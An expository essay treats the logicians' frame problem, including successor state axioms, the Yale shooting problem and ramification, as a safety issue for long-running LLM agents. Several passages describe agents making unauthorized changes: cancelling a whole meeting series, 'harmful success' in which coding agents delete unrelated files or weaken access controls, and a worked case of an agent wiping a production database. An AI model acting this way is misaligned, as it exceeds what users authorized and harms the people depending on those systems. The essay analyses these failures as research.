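# Keeping track of the world's state as a safety requirement for long-running AI agents

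## What is the frame problem, and what does a long task demand of an agent?

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. It arose when McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to write down in formal logic the facts a program would need in order to plan. People assume that a chair keeps its colour when they move it, but a program that reasons by strict deduction has to be given that fact and a great many others like it.

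For decades, mostly logicians and philosophers studied the frame problem. It now matters in practice because language models work as agents, running in a loop where they choose a tool call, read the result and choose again. Agents edit code, manage calendars and administer databases, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Along the way, they repeat work they have already done, act on facts that are no longer true, and damage things nobody asked them to touch. These all look like mistakes about what has changed and what has not. How far they are instances of the frame problem matters for safety, because better record-keeping might fix some of them, while others require the agent to check the current state of the world again.

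### The agent loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

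*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that every call to a model starts from scratch, and that the only information available to it is the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take in at once. Training gives the model general knowledge, such as the fact that databases have tables, but it cannot supply the state of a particular database this morning. For that, the agent depends on the text in the window and on whatever files or memory its tools can read.

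So an agent has a transcript rather than a store of the world's current state. Bolin describes what Codex does when the working directory, the folder in which commands run, changes in the middle of a conversation. Codex leaves the earlier message that names the old folder and adds a new message at the end, because an unchanged beginning lets the server reuse computation from the previous call. The prompt then contains two working directories, and the model has to infer that the later one is current.

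Transcripts also outgrow the window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continues from a summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Agents can also write notes to files and read them later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a complete log of events outside the window and lets the harness fetch any part of it. The weakness of trimming and summarizing, as Anthropic acknowledges there, is that it is hard to know which tokens (the word fragments that models process) later turns will need.

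An agent may fail to use even text that is still in its context window. Anthropic reports that a model recalls information from its context less well as the context gets longer, an effect known as context rot. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent cannot treat a long prompt as durable memory, and *InfiAgent* (2026) responds by moving the task's long-term state out of the prompt and into files. This helps with forgetting, but it does not by itself keep the information current, because a file, like a transcript, contains what somebody took to be true when writing it.

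### Inferring the present from old observations

A tool result describes the world at one moment. If an agent lists a folder at step 10 and edits one of the files at step 300, it is assuming that the file still exists and has the same contents. Whether that is true depends on what the agent and everyone else with access to the folder have done since step 10.

McCarthy and Hayes called facts that can change over time "fluents." They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, which no program could describe in full. A fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. Whether it is raining at a given place is a fluent, true in some situations and false in others. The contents of a file and the database that a program is using are also fluents.

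One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples shows the agent's problem on a small scale. A program directs a walk 17 blocks south, a right turn, and then a walk to Chestnut Street. The number of blocks walked so far is a variable in the computer's memory, so the program can look it up at any time. The name on the street sign is a fluent, and they point out that reading it requires an action of observation.

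In practice, an agent checks a few facts before each step and carries the rest forward from earlier, instead of observing everything again. Suppose a task involves 2,000 facts and each takes 64 tokens to read. Reading them all would take 128,000 tokens, the entire context window of GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses as its example. Newer models have larger windows, but the agent would still have to reread everything at every step, and some of the facts could change while it was reading.

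The longer a task runs, the riskier it is to assume that facts learned earlier still hold. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step a given fact has one chance in a thousand of changing for good. After 300 steps it still holds with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If the next action depends on ten such facts, each changing independently, the chance that all ten still hold is about 5%. Real facts change at very different rates, and an agent has a record of many of the changes because it made them itself, but an assumption that is harmless over five steps can still become unreliable over several hundred.

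Decision theory has a standard model for this predicament, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an actor must choose without seeing the full state of the world, and *Agent-BRACE* (2026) places long agent tasks within it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) uses the same framework to write down what an ideal agent would have, a belief state:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the interaction up to step $t$, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability, given that history, that the world is in state $s$. An ordinary agent does not store this distribution. It has the history, or a summary of it, and the model has to work out the current state from that at each call. The paper argues that the next barrier to reliable long tasks is keeping a usable picture of the current world, and that retaining more history will not be enough.

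### Three ways to go wrong

A repeated action is a tool call that has the same arguments and result as an earlier call to the same tool. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. Agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated themselves in 29.0% of tasks when the full history was in the context window, and in 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps. Lost records therefore explain much of the repetition, but something else must explain the 29.0% that occurred with the full history available.

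A stale belief is a stored or assumed fact that was true when it was recorded but no longer is. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who lives in Seattle later mentions getting the utilities connected at a new flat in Portland. The user never says they have left Seattle, but an assistant that still plans around Seattle is acting on a stale belief. The connection can be less direct, as when a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg. The injury rules out cycling to work for now, though the user has not mentioned cycling again. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) examines a less excusable case, in which a tool holds the correct current value and the agent follows its old memory anyway.

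An unintended side effect is a change to the world that falls outside what the user authorized. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting, and it cancels the whole recurring series. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. The share was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only for success would have missed most of the unauthorized changes. Most of that 12.8% comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same pattern in coding agents and calls it "harmful success". The agent finishes the job but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls, and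 the user may assume all is well because the job is done.

A side effect is an effect the agent had no permission to cause, while a stale belief is one that is no longer true. An agent can therefore exceed its permissions even when its picture of the world is perfectly accurate, and can happen to do no harm when that picture is false.

### The problem as posed in 1969

The usual textbook illustration involves painting an object and moving it. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has two effect rules, statements of what an action makes true:

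- after someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c;
- after someone moves object x to place p, x is at p.

Suppose object A starts out red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. From the two rules for painting and moving, however, a program can deduce only that A is in the garden. The painting rule makes A blue immediately after it is painted, but neither rule excludes the possibility that moving A then changes its colour, for example to green.

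The obvious fix is to add the missing facts that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting an object doesn't change its position. A statement that a given action doesn't change a given fluent is called a frame axiom. With these two axioms, the program can deduce that A is blue and in the garden.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the difficulty when they tried to prove, from premises about looking up a number in the phone book and dialling it, that a caller would end up in conversation with the other person. The proof failed because nothing in the premises guaranteed that, after looking up the number, the caller still had a telephone or the other person was still at home. They added both as hypotheses, called the additions "quite ad hoc", and noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* quotes Hayes still complaining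 about these lists in 1987: "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it."

In the painting example, two actions and two fluents make four pairs. In two of the pairs, the action changes the fluent, and effect rules cover those. The other two need frame axioms. In general, M actions and N fluents need almost M times N frame axioms, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. An agent with 50 tools and 2,000 facts to track has 100,000 pairs. If each tool changes ten facts, 500 pairs need effect rules and 99,500 need frame axioms, and one more tool would add nearly 2,000 frame axioms. Rules with variables reduce the number, since one axiom can cover the colour of every object, but the total still grows as a product of actions and fluents.

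Logicians have since found ways to avoid the list, such as successor state axioms, which give each fluent a single formula covering everything that can change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved. Philosophers had meanwhile applied the name to the wider question of how a reasoner knows which of its beliefs to reconsider when it acts. Daniel Dennett raised this question in 1978 and Jerry Fodor in 1983. Fodor thought it was a fundamental obstacle to computational theories of the mind because anything could turn out to be relevant.

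### The wrong database

A company keeps two databases. Staging is a test copy that engineers may empty whenever they need to. Production holds the customers' data and feeds the public site. An agent is assigned to refresh staging and has three actions: point(d) connects the agent to database d, wipe empties the connected database, and load refills it. The fluents are Target(d), true when the agent is connected to d; Empty(d), true when d contains no data; and Down, true when the public site is down, which happens exactly when production is empty.

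The agent connects to staging, and the tool confirms the connection. While the agent does a long stretch of other work, a colleague deploys a new version of the company's software, which repoints the agent's connection to production. The agent receives no message about this, and its context window still contains the earlier confirmation, which was correct when it arrived. The agent then runs the wipe, which empties production and takes the site down.

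The agent's belief about the connection was stale, and emptying production was a side effect that nobody had authorized. But the agent may have made no mistake about its own actions, because something else changed the connection's target. Of the agent's three actions, only `point` changes the target, and the agent had not used it again. A complete set of frame axioms for those actions would still have supported the conclusion that the connection led to staging.

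The outage is a separate problem. The effect rule for wipe covers only the connected database, but the site also goes down because production is empty. An agent that knew which database it was connected to, but considered only the direct effect of wiping it, could still have missed that customers would lose the site.

The agent can also do damage by repeating steps, even when no colleague is involved. Suppose it wipes staging and loads new data, and compaction then drops both steps from the context window. If the agent starts the refresh again, the second wipe destroys the data it just loaded.

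## How did logicians solve the frame problem, and what did they have to assume?

Logicians solved the frame problem with successor state axioms, which list the possible causes of change for each fluent (a property of the world that can change). If none of those causes has occurred, the fluent keeps its value. Raymond Reiter published this solution in 1991, building on ideas from Haas, Pednault and Schubert, as *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) recounts. It works only if the lists are complete and the reasoner knows what has happened. An agent working among other people and programs will often have incomplete lists and not know everything that has happened.

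### Situations as histories

Reiter worked in the situation calculus, a form of standard first-order logic that John McCarthy introduced in 1963 for reasoning about change. For McCarthy and Hayes, a situation was a complete state of the universe, but in the modern version it is the sequence of actions performed so far. Reiter said in a 1997 debate in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

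The constant $S_0$ stands for the situation before any action, and $do(a,s)$ for the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. An agent that has connected to staging and then wiped it is in the situation $do(\mathrm{wipe}, do(\mathrm{point}(\mathrm{staging}), S_0))$. Brachman and Levesque (2003) point out in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that picking up two blocks in different orders leads to different situations, even if the resulting states are indistinguishable. A situation therefore resembles an agent's transcript, from which a reasoner has to work out the state of the world.

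Each fluent takes a situation as its last argument. The wrong-database example from the previous section has four effect rules, in which the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

- $\mathrm{Target}(d, do(\mathrm{point}(d), s))$: after the agent points at database $d$, it is connected to $d$.
- $e \neq d \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Target}(d, do(\mathrm{point}(e), s))$: pointing at a different database ends the connection to $d$.
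- $\mathrm{Target}(d,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Empty}(d, do(\mathrm{wipe}, s))$: wiping empties the connected database.
- $\mathrm{Target}(d,s) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Empty}(d, do(\mathrm{load}, s))$: loading fills it.

Suppose the agent connects to staging, wipes it and is about to load new data. The frame problem arises again here. The rule for wiping contains nothing about the connection, so it doesn't follow that the agent is still connected to staging or that the new data will go there.

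### Why classical logic has no room for a default

The natural remedy is inertia, the default assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. A reasoner that concludes "still connected to staging" because it has heard of no change must withdraw that conclusion if it hears of one. Classical logic can't express such a default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student assumes that next Thursday will be typical, and drops the assumption on learning that the adviser will be away.

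Around 1980, logicians began to build "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Reiter proposed a frame default: if a fluent holds before an action, we can conclude that it holds afterwards, provided that this contradicts nothing else. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* gives an example in which Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob goes in. By default, Alice is still inside and Carol is still outside. We can't conclude that Bob is still outside, because that would contradict the rule for entering.

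McCarthy took a different route. He wrote inertia with an escape clause, the predicate Ab for "abnormal":

$$\mathrm{Holds}(f,s) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Ab}(f,a,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Holds}(f, do(a,s))$$

A fact $f$ that holds in situation $s$ still holds after action $a$, unless $a$ is abnormal with respect to $f$. This rule alone saves no work, because someone would still have to prove that nearly every combination of fact, action and situation is normal. McCarthy therefore proposed considering only those models (ways the world could be that satisfy all the axioms) whose set of abnormalities cannot shrink. A reasoner then accepts whatever is true in all of these minimal models. This technique, which he called circumscription, amounts to assuming as little change as possible.

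### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott tested this on a short story in which a man is alive and somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. The axioms say that loading the gun makes it loaded, that shooting him with a loaded gun kills him (which is abnormal with respect to his being alive), and that normal facts persist. They list no effects for waiting. The man's death does not follow from these axioms, even though it is the obvious conclusion.

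Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected result. Nothing makes loading or waiting abnormal, so the man stays alive and the gun stays loaded until the shot, which kills him. Reasoning backwards from the end gives a different result. If shooting is normal with respect to the man's being alive, he survives, so the gun can't have been loaded at the time of the shooting. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it.

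| After | Expected outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| Waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| Shooting | Dead, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| The one abnormality | Shooting ends the man's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded after the wait, the shot causes an abnormality, and if it isn't, the wait causes one. Each model has exactly one abnormality, and the two are different, so both models are minimal. We can conclude only what is true in both models, which is that the man is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

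Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they rewrote the axioms for default logic. They concluded that minimizing abnormality ignores the order of events. Assuming normality at the earliest step first, so that changes happen as late as possible, gives the expected outcome. Yoav Shoham was then developing this principle. Hanks and McDermott thought it was right for their story but added a caveat that matters for long tasks: if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They were also unimpressed by more sophisticated versions of circumscription, because someone had to know the right answer beforehand to choose what to minimize.

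Lifschitz thinks that people drew too broad a lesson from the Yale shooting problem, which defeated one way of minimizing change but not default inertia itself. Hanks and McDermott had tested McCarthy's abnormality axioms in default logic, but not Reiter's frame default. Reiter's default later did well in logic programming, where a program can assume that a statement is false if it fails to prove it, and became the basis of working applications. The event calculus, a logic built around a record of timed events, can handle inertia in a similar way.

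The same problem can arise in the database example. Suppose the agent connects to staging, waits, and then runs the wipe. In one minimal model the wipe empties staging, and in another the connection lapses during the wait for no reason and staging stays full. A good theory of inertia has to exclude the second model because its change has no cause. But the connection in the previous section changed because of a colleague's deployment, and a theory of inertia gives no protection against causes that are missing from the record.

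### One formula per fluent

The approach that led to Reiter's solution starts from changes instead of actions, and lists what could have caused each kind of change. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, calls the resulting statements explanation closure axioms. In his example, a robot can stop holding an object only by putting it down or dropping it. If the robot walks across the room with the object, it has done neither, so it follows by ordinary deduction, without defaults, that the robot is still holding the object.

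Reiter showed how to get such axioms mechanically from the effect rules. For the database, the first step is to collect the rules for each fluent into a condition that makes it true and a condition that makes it false:

| Fluent | Becomes true when | Becomes false when |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Target}(d)$ | $a = \mathrm{point}(d)$ | $\exists e\,(a = \mathrm{point}(e) \wedge e \neq d)$ |
| $\mathrm{Empty}(d)$ | $a = \mathrm{wipe} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(d,s)$ | $a = \mathrm{load} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(d,s)$ |

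Here $\exists e$ means "for some database $e$". The completeness assumption is that these are the *only* conditions under which the fluents change. Let $\gamma^+_F$ be the condition that makes a fluent $F$ true and $\gamma^-_F$ the condition that makes it false. If $F$ was false and is now true, $\gamma^+_F$ must have held; if $F$ was true and is now false, $\gamma^-_F$ must have held. Brachman and Levesque call these two statements "disguised versions of frame axioms". They are equivalent to saying that a false fluent stays false unless $\gamma^+_F$ holds, and a true one stays true unless $\gamma^-_F$ holds.

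The last step joins everything into a successor state axiom, where ≡ means "exactly when":

$$F(do(a,s)) \equiv \gamma^+_F(a,s) \vee \big(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma^-_F(a,s)\big)$$

A fluent holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it held already and the action did not make it false. Joining the pieces takes two small assumptions: no action makes a fluent both true and false, and actions with different names are different actions. For the database, the result is:

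$$\mathrm{Target}(d, do(a,s)) \equiv a = \mathrm{point}(d) \vee \big(\mathrm{Target}(d,s) \wedge \neg\exists e\,(a = \mathrm{point}(e) \wedge e \neq d)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Empty}(d, do(a,s)) \equiv \big(a = \mathrm{wipe} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(d,s)\big) \vee \big(\mathrm{Empty}(d,s) \wedge \neg(a = \mathrm{load} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(d,s))\big)$$

Suppose both databases start out full and the agent points at staging. By the axiom for Target, it is now connected to staging and not to production. When the agent then wipes, staging becomes empty because the agent was connected to it. Production stays full because the agent was not connected to it and it was not already empty. The agent is still connected to staging, because wiping is not a pointing action. So the next load will fill staging, which the effect rules alone could not prove.

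The Yale shooting problem disappears too. No action in the story unloads the gun, so the axiom for the gun is $\mathrm{Loaded}(do(a,s)) \equiv a = \mathrm{load} \vee \mathrm{Loaded}(s)$. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills the man.

The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) states that the number of axioms grows only with the number of fluents. In the earlier example of 50 tools and 2,000 facts, 2,000 successor state axioms replace 99,500 frame axioms. Most of the new axioms are very short, because the tools can change at most 500 of the facts. Adding a tool that changes ten facts means editing ten axioms. But the saving depends on each fluent having few causes. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes that an axiom becomes very long if thousands or millions of actions can affect its fluent. A coding agent that may run any shell command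 comes close to this case, because countless different commands can alter a given file.

The logic no longer contains the default, but whoever writes the axioms still relies on it when they judge the list of causes to be complete. If deployments also turn out to change the connection, someone has to rewrite the axiom for Target. Until then, every conclusion deduced from it will follow logically but may be false.

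Schubert regarded the list of possible causes as a fact about the domain, which nobody should expect to derive automatically from the effect rules. Suppose a robot drops an object that breaks if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. Minimizing change leads to the conclusion that the object did not break and therefore was not fragile. With explanation closure, the reasoner can conclude only that the object may or may not have broken, which is all the available information justifies.

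### Indirect effects and preconditions

The public site is down exactly when production is empty: $\mathrm{Down}(s) \equiv \mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}, s)$. Logicians call such a link between fluents a state constraint. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out that Reiter's basic solution assumes there are none. No action in the example has Down as a direct effect, so the recipe above yields an axiom under which Down never changes. After production is wiped, the constraint implies that the site is down, while the axiom implies that it is still up. This is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

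This is the ramification problem, the problem of accounting for indirect effects. Here the repair takes one line. Since Down and Empty(production) always agree, the axiom for Empty, applied to production, also gives the axiom for Down:

$$\mathrm{Down}(do(a,s)) \equiv \big(a = \mathrm{wipe} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production},s)\big) \vee \big(\mathrm{Down}(s) \wedge \neg(a = \mathrm{load} \wedge \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production},s))\big)$$

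A reasoner with this axiom can predict the outage directly from the wipe. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives a general procedure for compiling constraints into successor state axioms in this way.

McIlraith's example is the water supply of a power plant. If the power supply and the pump are both working normally and the pump is on, water enters a pipe called the header. When somebody turns the pump on, minimizing change gives three models: in one, water enters the header; in another, the power supply fails; in the third, the pump fails. Each involves one further change, so minimization can't choose between them, as in the Yale shooting problem. McIlraith solves this by reading the constraint as running from causes to effect, so that it can be used to explain changes in the water but not to infer faults in the pump. Her title includes "(Sometimes)"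 because the procedure requires the dependencies to run one way, without cycles. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) describes a related compilation, which starts from rules that state causes explicitly.

Constraints can also restrict which actions are possible. In McIlraith's plant, the pump and the manual filling system must never be on together, so nobody can start manual filling while the pump is running. The situation calculus handles this with one precondition axiom per action, which states when the action is possible. Brachman and Levesque's robot can pick up an object if and only if its hand is free, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. Such an axiom assumes that its list of conditions is complete, which is very hard to justify. For a wipe to work, the agent's account needs permission to delete data, no other program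 may have locked the database, the network has to stay up, and the list has no natural end. This is called the qualification problem. Successor state axioms don't help with it, because they describe what an action does when it works.

### Writing non-effects briefly and computing them cheaply

Reasoning can be slow even with few axioms. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is the effort of writing down what doesn't change, from the inferential frame problem, which is the effort of computing it. In his example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To derive her death, a reasoner must know that she was alive when she drank, but the premises establish only that she was alive at the start. The reasoner must apply the axiom for being alive separately to infer that she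 was still alive after the milk was poured.

Successor state axioms require one inference for each fact at each step, so carrying 2,000 facts through 300 steps would take 600,000 inferences. Thielscher's alternative treats the whole state as a single object and gives each action one axiom, which removes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. All other facts stay the same, so 300 updates are enough. (Updating a description after each action and discarding the history is called progression.) The method also works when the reasoner knows only part of the state. Schubert similarly defends the "sleeping dog" strategy of the early planning program STRIPS, which leaves every fact alone until an action changes it. He argues that this shortcut is logically sound if explanation closure axioms justify it. Thielscher proves that his axioms are essentially equivalent to Reiter's,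 so they depend on the same assumptions.

### Five conditions

An agent that reasons this way will be right about the present state of the world if five conditions hold. The database example shows how each can fail separately.

1. The rules list every direct effect. If wiping also reset the connection to some default database, the axiom for Target would be wrong. The effects must be definite as well: Brachman and Levesque note that an action like flipping a coin does not fit the required form, and a wipe that times out halfway is a similar case.
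2. The rules cover indirect effects. Without the link between production and the public site, the agent would expect the site to stay up after a wipe.
3. The preconditions are complete. If the agent's account has no permission to delete data and the tool fails silently, the agent will believe that staging is empty and load new data on top of the old.
4. The starting facts are right. Suppose an out-of-date configuration file gives the wrong address for staging. Every later inference can be flawless and still concern the wrong database.
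5. Every change comes from a recorded action. The colleague's deployment broke this condition.

The fifth condition is built into the situation calculus. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), which combines the calculus with language models, still defines the calculus as a language in which all changes result from actions. Brachman and Levesque list as one of its limitations that it includes no unobserved actions by other agents. Schubert remarked that even McCarthy and Hayes's frame axioms are implausible once there are several agents, because the person being called might leave home while the caller looks up the number.

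Current agent software can depend on the same condition. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. It looks up the tool's state while the model generates a call, because the record of past calls may not show, for example, whether an order can still be changed. The design still assumes that no other process modifies the tool's state.

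Better rules cannot correct an agent's conclusions if an action is missing from its history. Suppose someone adds deployments to the axiom for Target, as an action $\mathrm{repoint}(d)$ that connects the agent to $d$. The list of causes is now complete. But if no message about the deployment reaches the agent, $\mathrm{repoint}(\mathrm{production})$ never enters its history, and the agent will still deduce that it is connected to staging. It would have to check the connection itself to discover the change. Logicians have extended the calculus to cover knowledge and sensing actions, which inform an agent about the world without altering it.

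### Four kinds of failure

When an agent does damage, the remedy depends on which condition failed. The agent may also have acted badly even though no condition failed and it understood the state of the world.

| Failure | What went wrong | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence error | The agent had a record of every relevant event but was wrong about which facts still held | A notice that the connection has moved to production is in the context window, and the agent still believes it is connected to staging |
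| Missed consequence | The agent overlooked an indirect effect or a precondition | The agent knows that it is wiping production but does not realize that the site will go down |
| Unseen change | Nothing available to the agent recorded the change | The deployment moves the connection and no message arrives |
| Bad choice | The agent had the relevant facts right and chose wrongly | The agent knows that it is about to empty production and take the site down, and does it anyway |

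Only persistence errors belong to the frame problem. They include treating a changed fact as unchanged, treating an unchanged fact as changed, and not knowing an action's direct effects. Missed consequences belong to the ramification and qualification problems. A wrong starting fact usually counts as an unseen change, since the world changed before the task began and nobody told the agent. Simply misreading a tool's output falls outside this classification, because no theory of change would prevent it.

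Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, sorted the mistakes of language models in a similar way. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all now well behind the best models, puzzles about stacking blocks and moving crates, and read the wrong answers. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action had not touched, or failed to update one that it had, which Wu and Liu connect with the frame problem. Sometimes it moved a block to the table and overlooked that the block underneath was now clear, which they connect with the ramification problem. GPT-4o-mini in particular invented preconditions that the puzzle did not contain, which they connect with the qualification problem. In a further group of mistakes, the model got the initial state wrong. An agent at work can also fail by missing a change it did not see or by choosing the wrong action. The puzzles don't test the first,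 because they supply the starting facts and every action, and they reveal little about the second, because they only ask for judgments about given actions and plans.

Compaction makes it harder to distinguish persistence errors from unseen changes, because an agent may see an event and then lose every trace of it when the harness summarizes the transcript. The distinction depends on whether the record is still available, in the context window or in a file the agent reads, when the model chooses its next action. The agent that wipes staging a second time after compaction has the same evidence as one that never saw the first wipe. Its case is easier to fix, though, because the harness had the information and could have kept it, whereas the colleague's deployment never entered the record.

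One accident can also involve several failures. In the wrong-database case, a message about the deployment would have revealed the unseen change, but it would not have prevented a missed consequence.

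## Have language models made the frame problem go away?

Language models have freed agent builders from the logicians' version of the frame problem, because nobody has to write frame axioms for a neural network. The philosophers' version, the problem of how a reasoner finds what matters among everything it could consider, remains in a changed form. Training gives a model a good sense of what usually matters, but an agent still has to decide which facts to look up and when to stop looking. Models also make mistakes when predicting the result of a series of actions, though larger models make fewer if they write down the state after each action.

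### Inertia without axioms

ProRAC, the method Wu and Liu built for puzzles about actions, shows how much a language model fills in by itself. One of its test domains, Depots, has trucks, crates, pallets and hoists. The prompt describes in plain English what each action requires and changes. For driving a truck from A to B, the only listed effect is that the truck is at B. No rule covers the crates sitting on their pallets, the other trucks, or even the truck no longer being at A. A theorem prover would need axioms for all of these. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 usually inferred these facts correctly from the description and a few worked examples.

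They can do this because training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well, and in most text about moving trucks the warehouse stays put. Training also covers many exceptions, such as the cargo that travels with the truck.

Training on text also covers much of the qualification problem. Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* quotes John McCarthy on the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests using a bridge upstream, then a helicopter when told there is no bridge, and later objects that the boat might leak. Each reply requires adding another premise to the puzzle. People assume without being told that the boat works and that there is no other way across, and a model that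 has read thousands of such puzzles will normally assume the same.

Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett also quotes, pointed out that adding an axiom about relevance to a logical system still leaves all the unwanted theorems derivable, and adds new ones stating that they are irrelevant. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to give each earlier token a weight. Tokens with weights near zero barely affect the result, so the network can disregard a fact without first proving it irrelevant.

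Some of the logicians have changed course. Murray Shanahan, who published a book-length logical solution to the frame problem in 1997, now looks to deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. He recalls in Imperial College London's *Deep Learning* that he and others tried to put everyday concepts such as containers and obstructions into formal logic, which he now thinks took the concepts far from their roots in physical interaction with the world. According to lecture slides from IIT Delhi, AI researchers hardly discuss the wider frame problem any more, and deep learning may be dealing with it in practice.

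The habits a network learns this way can fail, though. A successor state axiom always implies that wiping a database leaves the connection unchanged. A language model will very probably reach the same conclusion, but the chance of at least one mistake grows when the agent has to reach it several hundred times in a row.

### The robots and the bomb

Dennett's essay opens with a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery and brings the bomb with it. The accident results from a missed consequence. R1 had in memory that the bomb was on the wagon, but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

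The robot's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

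Reiter's and Thielscher's methods shorten proofs like R1D1's about the walls. R2D1's problem would remain even if each proof took no effort to write, because the robot has to inspect a consequence in order to dismiss it, so dismissing it saves no work.

More knowledge wouldn't have helped either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has perfect probabilities for everything its action might bring about. It puts the chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon at 0.997 and the chance that the room contains no live elephants at 0.999996. It still has to find the first of these facts among all the others before the bomb explodes. R1D1 already believes everything it should, so Dennett rejects the suggestion that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what to believe on the evidence.

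This matters for language models because their great advantage is their broad knowledge. A model will answer yes if asked whether emptying a production database would take down the website that depends on it. In the wrong-database example, the agent has to use that knowledge at step 300, when its instructions concern only staging and nobody has asked about the website. A high score on questions about consequences does not establish that the agent will identify the relevant consequence without being asked.

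### When to stop thinking

Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must update its record of the cup's location and, if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon's location too. It can safely assume that everything else is unchanged only once it has found all such cases, and it is hard to see how it could ever know that it had.

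Fodor argued that an agent can't simply consider only the relevant facts, because anything might be relevant. The slides from IIT Delhi give an example adapted from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Someone who believes that margarine is a good substitute for butter hears about riots in Borneo over deforestation. If the margarine contains palm oil from Borneo, the riots are a reason to reconsider, though no one would have listed them in advance as relevant to that belief.

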